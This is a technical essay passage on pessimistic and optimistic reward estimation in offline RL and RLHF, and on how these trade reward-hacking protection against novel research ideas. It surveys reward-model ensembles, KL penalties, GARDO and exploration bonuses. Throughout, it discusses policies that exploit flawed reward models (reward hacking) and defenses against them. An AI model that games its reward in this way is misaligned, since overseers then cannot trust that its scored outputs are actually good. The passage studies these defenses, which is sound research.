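Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that the pessimistic penalty is the exploration bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning with its sign flipped. Their main theorem covers tasks with many steps, but a single choice among ideas shows how it works. Let $r(a)$ be the true reward of idea $a$, $\hat r(a)$ the estimate, and $\Gamma(a)$ a margin of error. The pessimistic rule picks the idea $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r - \Gamma$. If every true reward lies within its margin, and $a^*$ is the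 best idea, then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The first step uses the margin on the chosen idea, the second uses the rule, and the third uses the margin on the best idea. The system therefore loses at most twice the margin on the best idea, however uncertain it is about the bad ones. This matters because one overrated bad idea can ruin a method that trusts its estimates. But the guarantee is weak when the data on the best idea are poor. If the margin on that idea is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, but if the margin is 2, the loss could be as much as 4.

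The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards come from the same process the system will face, and that the margins hold for all options at once with high probability. Jin and colleagues do not assume that the data cover every option. For problems with a linear structure, they use a margin of the same form as Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty measure $U$. Margins based on the variance of an ensemble are not guaranteed to meet the second assumption. In the earlier example, the five judges gave the worthless idea C almost the same high score, so a margin based on their disagreement would have been far too narrow. Citation records violate the first assumption unless the laboratory's goal is citations.

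Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the limit in terms of how often the best option appears in the data. Their simplest model has a finite set of options with rewards between 0 and 1, and $N$ independent records of past trials. If the best option makes up a fraction $\mu(a^*)$ of the trials on average, let $C^* = 1/\mu(a^*)$. The penalty on an option with $N(a)$ records is

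$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{L}{2N(a)}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. Provided that $N \ge 8C^*\log(1/\delta)$, the chosen option falls short of the best one by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{L\,C^*}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$.

With a million records of 1,000 kinds of research idea and $\delta$ set to one in a million, the loss is at most about 0.03 if the best kind supplies a tenth of the records. If it supplies one record in 5,000, the bound rises to 0.65. If it supplies none, $C^*$ is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. The loss still cannot exceed 1, but that limit holds even without data.

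The algorithm gives an option with no records an estimated reward of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −1. In the same example, a kind of idea with eleven records, all of them complete failures, scores −0.99, so it ranks above a kind that nobody has tried. As the developer makes the penalty heavier, the rule approaches choosing the option with the most records, whatever their results. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this is an excellent rule when the best option makes up more than half of the data, as it might in records of expert decisions. It fails completely when the best option is in the minority.

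The guarantee also holds relative to any other option the records cover. A research system with this guarantee would rarely do much worse than the best well-documented direction, but the theorem would give it no reason to leave that direction.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when $C^*$ is at least 2, no rule using the same records can have a much better worst case than a pessimistic one, so it would be wrong to blame all this on pessimism. They also show that choosing the option with the highest average can be far worse, because an option tried once, with a lucky result, can displace a reliable one. Someone who thinks the trade-off is built in can accept both points, since they imply that collecting new data is the only dependable way out.

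A more serious objection is that this model treats every option separately, so trying one gives no information about another. Real reward models generalize between similar texts, and an untried research idea usually has something in common with ideas that people have tried. The bounds of Jin and colleagues allow for this in the linear case, where the uncertainty is large only if the best idea differs from the data in directions that the data barely cover.

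### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make conservatism the aim. They write that optimism is meant to encourage exploration, but "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". They define an ideal agent that would generally need too much computation to build. The agent has a set of world-models that predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and it updates their probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

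Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, for example running an experiment with a wholly new kind of training method. The agent's set includes a world-model $\mu_E$ that agrees with reality until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations cannot count against this model, because $E$ has never happened. While $\mu_E$ remains among the models under consideration, every plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's initial probability, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

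$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

With an initial probability of one in 1,000 and $\beta = 0.99999$, this is 1%.

The proof assumes that the set of world-models contains the true one and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It also assumes that a program within given limits on time and memory can recognize $E$. It does not assume that $E$ is bad. Cohen and Hutter see this as a strength, because the agent avoids catastrophes that its designers never thought to define. For research this is the difficulty, because the agent also avoids discoveries that nobody thought to define.

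Still, Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and it can earn more. For example, when the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But if a sufficiently pessimistic agent outdoes its mentor, it does so mostly by choosing better among kinds of action that have precedents. New kinds of action must come from the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of asking the mentor falls toward zero.

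For a given $\beta$, the bound is tighter for events whose world-model $\mu_E$ has a higher initial probability. If the initial probabilities favor simple models, the agent most reliably avoids novelties that can be described briefly, such as an entirely new class of method. It may still take steps that are new only in some intricate detail, whereas many scientists would want the opposite.

### How a penalty becomes entrenched

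So far the penalty on an unfamiliar idea has been constant, but it can matter more once results feed back into the reward model. Lin and colleagues kept their reward model accurate by running the policy's top-rated proposals and adding the outcomes to its records. Their system did not penalize uncertainty. If it had, unfamiliar proposals would have reached the top of the list less often, and the new records would have described mostly familiar ones. The reward model would have become more certain about familiar ideas and stayed as uncertain as before about the rest.

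Organization theorists call a closely related pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explores how resistance to change could arise from the way learners repeat successful actions, rather than from traits such as risk aversion, which are the usual explanation.

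Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the mechanism in a learner that pursues options that look good and avoids options that look bad. Further trials correct the learner's overestimates, but its underestimates remain because it stops trying those options. Denrell extends the theory to learners that sample the worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely, which fits a policy that still occasionally proposes something unusual.

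In the usual version, the underestimate comes from bad luck, such as a poor first result. A pessimistic reward model is designed to underestimate, and the underestimate is largest where the model has the least data.

For example, a laboratory might score ideas by their mean minus their variance ($\lambda = 1$). Familiar ideas have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2, while novel ideas have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.5. The familiar ideas score higher, 0.8 to 0.7, so the laboratory tests them. Each test yields a label with a noise variance of 0.2, so $n$ labels reduce the variance of the familiar ideas to $0.2/(n+1)$. If the labels average 1.0, the mean does not change.

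| Labels on familiar ideas | Familiar score | Novel score | Familiar lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The familiar ideas' lead more than doubles after four labels, although the laboratory has learned nothing bad about the novel ideas and their estimated mean is still higher. If the laboratory had tested a novel idea once and got a result of 1.2, its variance would have fallen to 0.14 and its score would have risen to 1.06, higher than the familiar ideas' score after four labels.

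The lead can never exceed 0.30, so this part of the damage levels off, but the policy's behavior can keep changing. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, each round multiplies the odds in favor of familiar ideas by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the KL coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.1 and the reference model proposes novel ideas 10% of the time, the first round, with a lead of 0.10, reduces their share to 3.9%. If the developer then uses the resulting policy as the reference model for the second round, the lead of 0.26 reduces the share to 0.3%. Each later round would divide the share by about 20. Soon, even a laboratory that tested proposals at random would almost never draw a novel one.

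The process corrects itself if the true value of the familiar ideas is below 0.70, because enough tests will show this and the novel ideas will then rank higher. Assuming normal distributions, the probability that the true value is this low is about 25% at the start and about 7% after four labels that average 1.0. Such a laboratory would eventually abandon a familiar direction that performed badly, but it could stay indefinitely with a merely decent one.

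Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, study a harsher version, in which an organization's information becomes more precise with each opportunity it accepts but falls back to a baseline with each rejection. A research group that gave up a field and lost its expertise would be in a similar position. Even in this version, the effect of history is not simple, because accepting an opportunity has two informational effects that can work against each other.

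Nobody appears to have trained a pessimistic idea generator through several rounds and measured what happened to its unfamiliar proposals. The argument for entrenchment therefore rests on the mechanism, which requires two conditions.

### When the mechanism applies

The argument requires the reward model to be uncertain enough about the novel ideas that they lose. In the example, the two kinds of idea tie at a $\lambda$ of about 0.67. At 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-N sampling, the novel ideas score higher, at 0.95 to 0.90. The laboratory then tests them first, and their variance falls instead. A modest change in $\lambda$ can thus determine which ideas accumulate evidence. If all the judges in an ensemble agree about an idea, a penalty on disagreement does not lower its score, however new the idea may seem to a scientist.

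Labels on familiar ideas can also reduce uncertainty about novel ones, if the two share features that affect the score. Suppose a novel idea has a variance of 0.5, part of which comes from shared features, and four labels shrink that part to a fifth, as they do for the familiar ideas. The novel idea overtakes the familiar ones if the shared part is more than 65% of the total. A known method applied in a new field might share that much. Entrenchment is worst for ideas that have little in common with anything the laboratory already tests, which are the ideas Byrnes's remark is about.

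The other condition, that labels come only from ideas the system selects, usually doesn't hold at present. Scientific Judge learned from papers that human scientists chose to write, and those scientists will go on trying things that no idea generator recommended. A developer who retrained the judge on each year's new papers would get evidence about unfamiliar directions without testing any of them. A laboratory could also reserve some of its experiments for uncertain ideas. The condition comes closer to holding in a system like that of Lin and colleagues, where the new records come from the policy's own top-rated proposals. It would also come closer to holding across a field if most of its scientists chose their projects with similar tools, because the new papers would then reflect the same penalties.

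## The view that better-aimed defenses can spare good new ideas

The argument for a built-in trade-off between safety and originality assumes that a developer knows only that a proposal is unfamiliar and that its score is therefore unreliable. Often the developer knows more. A second judge may disagree with the first in a revealing way, or the high score may come from a feature that past hacks shared. If such evidence helps separate good unfamiliar proposals from bad ones, a defense can use it, and the trade-off is partly due to poorly targeted defenses. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most directly, arguing that only outputs with a spuriously high reward need a penalty, and that penalizing everything else slows learning and keeps the policy from discovering good outputs that the reference model lacks.

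### Two weak defenses in place of a strong one

The founding result for this view comes from chat experiments by Coste and colleagues, who optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against their five-model ensembles and measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

The best-of-N experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Over that range, the minimum rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels.

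Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the responses significantly worse.

The weaker KL penalty should let the policy move further from the reference model, but this is an inference from the coefficients. Coste and colleagues measured response quality, not originality. They used one dataset and never updated their reward models during training. They leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers update the reward models.

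### Penalizing single responses

The KL penalty applies to the policy's whole distribution of outputs. Huang and colleagues propose a related method that limits how far the distribution of responses chosen by best-of-N can drift from the model's ordinary distribution. Yu and colleagues call this method "overly conservative in practice" because it treats all out-of-distribution responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Some of those responses are better than usual and only slightly unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues calculate their own caution penalty separately for each response.

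One test of caution used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Without caution, choosing the highest-reward response out of 512 gave an accuracy of 71.5%, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer responses. With caution, the accuracy at 512 responses was 81.1%, close to its peak of 82.6%.

One of their comparisons suggests that the kind of unfamiliarity a defense measures matters. In an older version of the method, the predictor imitates a network with random weights instead of the reward model, so the features have no particular connection to quality. With a penalty weight of 0.8 in both cases, accuracy at 512 was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the random ones.

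### Doing without the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, remove the KL penalty altogether and put all the pessimism into the reward model. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model $r$ to minimize

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + c\,L(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's outputs, $\pi_r$ is best-of-64 sampling with $r$, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons in the training data. The first two terms lower the scores of the outputs that this sampling selects, relative to the reference model's outputs. The third term, with weight $c$, penalizes any change that makes $r$ fit the human comparisons worse.

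Suppose the reward model overrates long summaries. Selection will pick long summaries, and fine-tuning will lower their scores unless the human comparisons justify them. The conference version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the fine-tuned reward model had little bias toward long responses. This method does not penalize an output merely for being unfamiliar. But if the reward model rates a good unfamiliar output highly enough for it to be selected, fine-tuning will push its score down too, and the data contain little evidence to support a high score.

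Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts, and another language model compared the results with summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

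Without any defense, the policy moved a long way and its summaries became very bad. With the pessimistic reward model, it also moved a long way, but the summaries stayed good. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty rules out good policies merely because they are distant. The third row supports this conclusion, since adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered performance by 4.8 points. Developers who combine defenses can evidently end up with too much pessimism. However, the theoretical guarantee from Xu and colleagues has the familiar limit that it compares the result only with policies that the data cover.

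Gradient regularization could also replace the KL penalty. It penalizes large gradients during training, which are not directly connected to how familiar an output is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the method outperformed the KL penalty, with a clear advantage when the reward model was weak.

### Distance is not originality

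A divergence of 114 may sound like a very creative policy. But a summary has to report what is in the post, so a summarizer has little room for new ideas however far it moves. Most of the movement was presumably in wording, length and style. The policy also moved about 12 times as far as the one with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, for a gain of 0.6 points against human summaries. (Direct comparisons were kinder to it, with win rates between 50.1% and 72.0% against six other methods.)

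A policy can also become much more original without moving far. Suppose the reference model proposes some brilliant idea once in a million attempts, and training produces a policy that proposes it once in ten. If nothing else changes, the divergence is

$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 1.06 \text{ nats}.$$

That is far less than the 9.2 that the ordinary KL-penalized summarizer used. So KL divergence, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether a defense has left room for new ideas. Experiments that report only quality and KL divergence, like those on chat and summaries, can show that a policy was free to move, but not whether it would move toward unconventional research.

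### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10% of the outputs in each batch. The policy generates images and trains against a single reward, while two auxiliary reward models serve only as a check. For each image $x$, let $w(x)$ be the share of the batch that it beats on the main reward, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ the shares that it beats according to the auxiliary models. Its suspicion score is

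$$U(x) = w(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2}.$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but only 20% and 30% on the two auxiliary rewards scores 0.70 and will probably be penalized. If the auxiliary figures are 85% and 90%, it scores 0.075 and probably won't be. Unlike an ensemble's variance penalty, GARDO's rule targets only outputs that the main reward ranks much higher than the auxiliary models do, so an image that the auxiliary models rank higher than the main reward does won't be penalized.

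For research, the main reward might come from a citation judge and the two checks from models that assess soundness and feasibility. An unfamiliar proposal would avoid the penalty if the checks also ranked it above most of its rivals. If only the citation judge ranked a good proposal highly, the defense could not distinguish it from a reward hack.

On a task that requires images to match complicated descriptions, training without a KL penalty raised the main reward from 0.63 to 0.95. But the average score from a separate model of human preferences, not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With a uniform KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, the preference score was 10.17, but the main reward reached only 0.81. GARDO matched the 0.95 reached without a penalty, while the preference score fell only to 9.27.

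*IR³* (2026) describes a still more direct approach, which splits the learned reward into a part that reflects legitimate features and a part that reflects hacks, then trains the policy on the first part or subtracts the second as a penalty. In another version, the penalty grows when hacking exceeds a set ceiling and shrinks when hacking falls below it. An original proposal would lose no reward unless it triggered the features of a known hack. But the developer has to identify the hacks first, and Yu and colleagues consider it intractable to characterize every possible one.

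### Typical answers and original ideas

The main objection to this evidence is that typical answers score well on these tasks. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward on GSM8K and chose the most typical of the 512 responses, they scored 80.3%. Typicality alone therefore accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points by which caution beat the reward model, and combining it with the reward added only 0.8.

On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, adding the reward did harm, as it had on BigBench-Hard.

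| Choosing among 512 responses by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and typicality | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Typicality alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

At $N = 1$, all three methods return the only response, so they have the same accuracy. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by reward never exceeded about 17% accuracy at any $N$, so a randomly drawn response is right at most about 17% of the time. The most typical of 512 responses was right more often than that, so typicality was itself a sign of correctness.

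Part of the explanation is formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, but some ignore the required format, and choosing by typicality filters those out. A more general reason may be that a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct solutions tend to resemble one another. In research, however, a proposal that resembles most of the others is probably one that somebody has already tried.

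Selection is also easier in mathematics. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a set of 512 responses contains at least one correct solution 99.4% of the time, and the defense only has to avoid discarding it. But if the model proposes a particular breakthrough once in a million attempts, the chance that it appears among 512 proposals is about 0.05%. Training would first have to make such proposals more common, and a penalty on atypical outputs discourages them.

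Yu and colleagues' theorem about caution rests on the same assumption. They represent each response as a list of familiar and unfamiliar features. The reward model is right about the familiar features but can be arbitrarily wrong about the rest, and true quality depends only on the familiar ones. Under these and some further conditions, the response chosen with caution gets closer to the best available one, in relative terms, as N grows. They present this as a simplified setting, and in it no response can be good because of something unfamiliar.

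Without that assumption, suppose that familiar and unfamiliar features contribute independently to true quality, that both contributions are normally distributed, and that a selector gives no credit for the unfamiliar features. If the unfamiliar features account for half of the variance in quality, the selector gets at most $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of the gain over an average response that a perfect selector would get. If they account for 90%, it gets at most 32%. The unfamiliar share is probably close to zero in school mathematics. Nobody knows what it is for research proposals, and it may be largest in the fields where new ideas matter most.

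This objection applies most strongly to the caution penalty, which measures typicality directly. It also applies, though less strongly, to the chat and summary experiments. Those tasks have no single right answer, but a good summary is usually one the reference model might plausibly write.

### Counting to ten

The best reply from supporters of better-aimed defenses is an experiment by He and colleagues in which the right output was rare. They trained an image generator on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven.

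| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Uniform KL penalty, coefficient 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Uniform KL penalty, coefficient 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No KL penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The base model drew ten objects correctly about once in a hundred attempts. The stronger uniform penalty limited this ability, while GARDO strengthened it more than training with no penalty did. A defense against reward hacking therefore doesn't have to suppress everything that the reference model rarely does.

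The table is weaker evidence for precise aim than it seems. Reducing the uniform penalty from 0.04 to 0.01 improved accuracy on ten objects nearly as much as removing it, so a blunt penalty did little harm there once it was weak enough. GARDO's further 10-point gain can't come simply from exempting more images, because the run it beat had no penalty at all. The gain may come from suppressing hacks, or from two other parts of the method. GARDO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, and it gives extra credit to above-average images that differ from the others in their group. In a toy problem, this diversity bonus alone was enough to find a high-reward cluster to which the reference model gave a tenth of the usual probability.

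Drawing ten objects is a small step from drawing nine, and anyone can check the result by counting. Applying the same approach to research would require a similar check on proposals that depart much further from the training data.

Such a test would be possible in the setting of Lin and colleagues, where researchers can run each proposed change to a small language model. Suppose they ran 1,000 unfamiliar proposals and found that 20 worked. They could then adjust a uniform KL penalty and a better-aimed defense until each admitted 49 of the 980 failures, and count the successes each admitted. If the uniform penalty admitted 1 of the 20 and the better-aimed defense admitted 10, the result would support this view, even though most of the admitted proposals would still be failures. If both admitted 1, the better-aimed defense would have no advantage for new ideas, however much it improved the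 average proposal.

The researchers would have to decide which proposals counted as unfamiliar without using the defense's own detector, perhaps by asking scientists in the field. At the cost per trial that Lin and colleagues estimate, testing all 1,000 proposals would cost roughly $625,000. A test with 100 proposals would cost a tenth as much but yield only about two successes. Nobody appears to have run either version.

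## The view that uncertainty is a reason to test an idea

A laboratory first decides whether to spend a little money testing an unfamiliar proposal, and only later whether to commit its main effort to it. Testing a bad idea wastes only that money, while committing to one can waste years of work. On this view, a developer can use optimism to choose what to investigate and pessimism to decide what to commit to.

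A forum commenter made a similar argument in reply to Byrnes's remark that an out-of-distribution penalty would also block novel ideas. The commenter accepts a heavy penalty, suggesting a rule of thumb of subtracting five standard deviations from the estimated reward, but argues that a system that tracks its own uncertainty can also reduce that uncertainty. If a plan might be very good or very bad, the priority becomes finding a safe way to learn which, such as a small experiment. Training would then need two signals, one for whether to carry out the plan and one for how urgently to investigate it, while reinforcement learning normally provides only one. The commenter's earlier post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, discusses AI systems that can do scientific research and act on their current understanding of human preferences while learning more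 about them.

The commenter also thinks statisticians solved overoptimization decades ago. That seems too strong for reward models, since the solution needs a good estimate of uncertainty, and five judges that share a mistake will hardly disagree. But the distinction between testing and committing doesn't depend on this claim.

### What a test is worth

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when such tests are worth running in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model, a searcher faces several closed boxes and knows what each one costs to open and how likely it is to contain each possible prize. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found.

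Suppose a familiar project yields a reward of 1.0 for certain, and a novel one yields 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The novel project has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.89, so a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its score to about −0.05. A laboratory that has to commit today should choose the familiar project, with or without the penalty.

Now suppose that a test costing 0.2 reveals the novel project's value first. The laboratory can take the 3 if it is there and fall back on the familiar project if it isn't:

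$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1.0 - 0.2 = 1.4.$$

With a test of cost $c$, this plan is worth $1.6 - c$, so testing beats the familiar project at any cost below 0.6.

To choose among several possible tests, Weitzman gives each project an index $z$, the certain payoff at which the searcher would be indifferent between testing the project and not bothering. It solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(X - z,\, 0)\right],$$

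where $X$ is the project's unknown payoff. For the novel project, $0.2 = 0.3\,(3 - z)$, which gives a $z$ of about 2.33. The best strategy is to test the project with the highest index, then the next highest, and to stop once the best payoff in hand exceeds every remaining index.

A third project that pays 9 with probability 0.1 has the same mean as the novel one but a much larger variance.

| Project | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Value of testing it first (cost 0.2) | Index $z$ |
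|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for certain | 1.0 | 1.00 | no test needed | 1.00 |
| 3 with probability 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 1.4 | 2.33 |
| 9 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.75 | 1.6 | 7.00 |

The variance penalty and Weitzman's index rank the three projects in opposite orders. Variance makes a project more valuable when the laboratory can test it first, because the laboratory keeps the good outcomes and drops the bad ones. If the laboratory starts with the long shot and tests the other novel project only if the long shot fails, the search is worth 1.96, almost twice the value of the familiar project.

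Weitzman's searcher learns the exact contents of a box. Suppose instead that the test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. A pass then raises the first novel project's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.63 and its mean to 1.89. For a laboratory that chooses by the mean, testing is still worth 1.34 minus the cost of the test. But a laboratory that applies the variance penalty when it commits to a project would score the novel one at 0.85 after a pass and still choose the familiar one, so a single test could not change its choice. After two independent passes the score would be 2.12, and the laboratory would switch. Combining optimistic testing with pessimistic commitment therefore works only when the tests can provide enough evidence to overcome the pessimism.

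### Optimism in preference learning

Nobody can write down the probability of every payoff for a free-text proposal, so reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of optimism that adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated reward. In the earlier example with five judges, this bonus moved the ecological idea B ahead of the hack C, so the laboratory would test B first and C second. Testing C would also be useful, because all five judges overrate it and only a result from outside the ensemble can expose the error.

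Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put optimism and pessimism into one formula for training on human comparisons. They choose the reward model

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \left\{ \ell(r, \mathcal{D}) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r) \right\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi \left\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \right\}.$$

The term $\ell(r, \mathcal{D})$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons, and $J^*(r)$ is the most reward any policy could achieve if $r$ were correct. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term, and $s$ sets its sign. The sign is $+1$ when people keep labeling new outputs during training (the online setting) and $-1$ when the comparisons are fixed (the offline setting). Among reward models that fit about equally well, the formula therefore favors the one with the highest $J^*(r)$ in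 the online setting and the lowest in the offline setting.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so without some constraint a reward model could raise $J^*$ by adding the same amount to every output. Cen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the average reward to be zero over a fixed distribution of calibration responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. The second term then takes a form that a developer can compute without estimating uncertainty at all:

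$$J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. Optimism pushes the policy away from the calibration responses, and pessimism pulls it toward them.

In the simplest case, each idea has its own reward, the calibration responses are familiar abstracts, and nobody has compared B with anything. The data then don't constrain B's reward, so the optimistic version raises it to the highest value allowed and the pessimistic version lowers it to the lowest. Once people compare B with other ideas, the first term moves B's reward toward the value those comparisons support.

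A high reward may still not get B tested, because the KL penalty holds back ideas that the reference model rarely proposes. If the reference model proposes B once in a million attempts and every other idea has a reward of 0, a reward of 2 for B raises its frequency to only about 7 in a million at $\beta = 1$. An optimistic reward model therefore has little effect on rare ideas unless the KL penalty is weak.

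For reward models with a linear structure, Cen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds of online training, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. In their small simulation with ten options, repeated 50 times, the optimistic method did slightly worse than a method without the extra term for about the first 100 rounds, then better over the long run, provided $\alpha$ was well chosen. A laboratory that closes an exploration program after a few disappointing rounds could therefore take the early losses without getting the later gains.

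The bound on the shortfall also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this factor to the choice of rival in each comparison. Under the standard model of preferences, an idea that is 5 points better than a mediocre rival beats it 99.3% of the time, and one that is 6 points better beats it 99.8% of the time. These rates are so close that it takes a great many comparisons with the mediocre rival to tell the two ideas apart, although the better one would win 73% of direct comparisons between them. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the optimism to an idea's chance of winning and periodically replace the policy that supplies the rivals with a better one. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the reward scale. For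 research, their analysis implies that judges should compare a bold proposal with the best current proposals, since they learn very little from seeing it beat an ordinary one.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, again use an explicit uncertainty bonus, which is large when two reward models that agree on all past comparisons could still disagree sharply about a new one. They add this bonus, whereas Zhang and colleagues subtract an uncertainty measure from the same family. Assuming a finite set of candidate reward models that includes the true one, they prove that the total shortfall grows only as $\log T$, for the KL penalty and for many other measures of drift. They note that the bonus can take a lot of computation to calculate in every round, and they offer a rule that needs less, based on how sensitive the best policy is to small changes in reward.

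### When an exploration bonus cancels out

An exploration bonus can also do nothing, or even make a policy more conservative. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine the bonus $J^*(r)$ in its basic form, without calibration. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and substituting it into the definition gives

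$$J^*(r) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

Rewards that differ by a constant lead to the same policy, so Li and colleagues replace $r$ with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which leads to the policy $\pi$. The bonus becomes

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y) = \beta \log 1 = 0.$$

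It is zero for every policy, so training with it produces the same policies as training without it.

The zero-average condition of Cen and colleagues prevents this cancellation because it fixes the constant that the derivation drops. Li and colleagues object that developers have no access to suitable calibration responses. In practice, developers substitute rejected responses from the comparisons, whose average reward may not be zero. Still, Li and colleagues accept that several existing bonuses work, and attribute this to approximations that make the code differ from the theory.

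The bonus can become harmful if the developer measures drift in another way. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, known as the forward KL divergence. Up to constants, the bonus is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

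which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. The supposed exploration bonus is really a second penalty on drift. Its upward push on the probability of each output is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. If the policy now proposes A and B 1% of the time each, while the reference model proposes A 10% of the time and B 0.01% of the time, the push on A is 1,000 times as strong. With another common measure, the Hellinger distance, it is about 32 times as strong.

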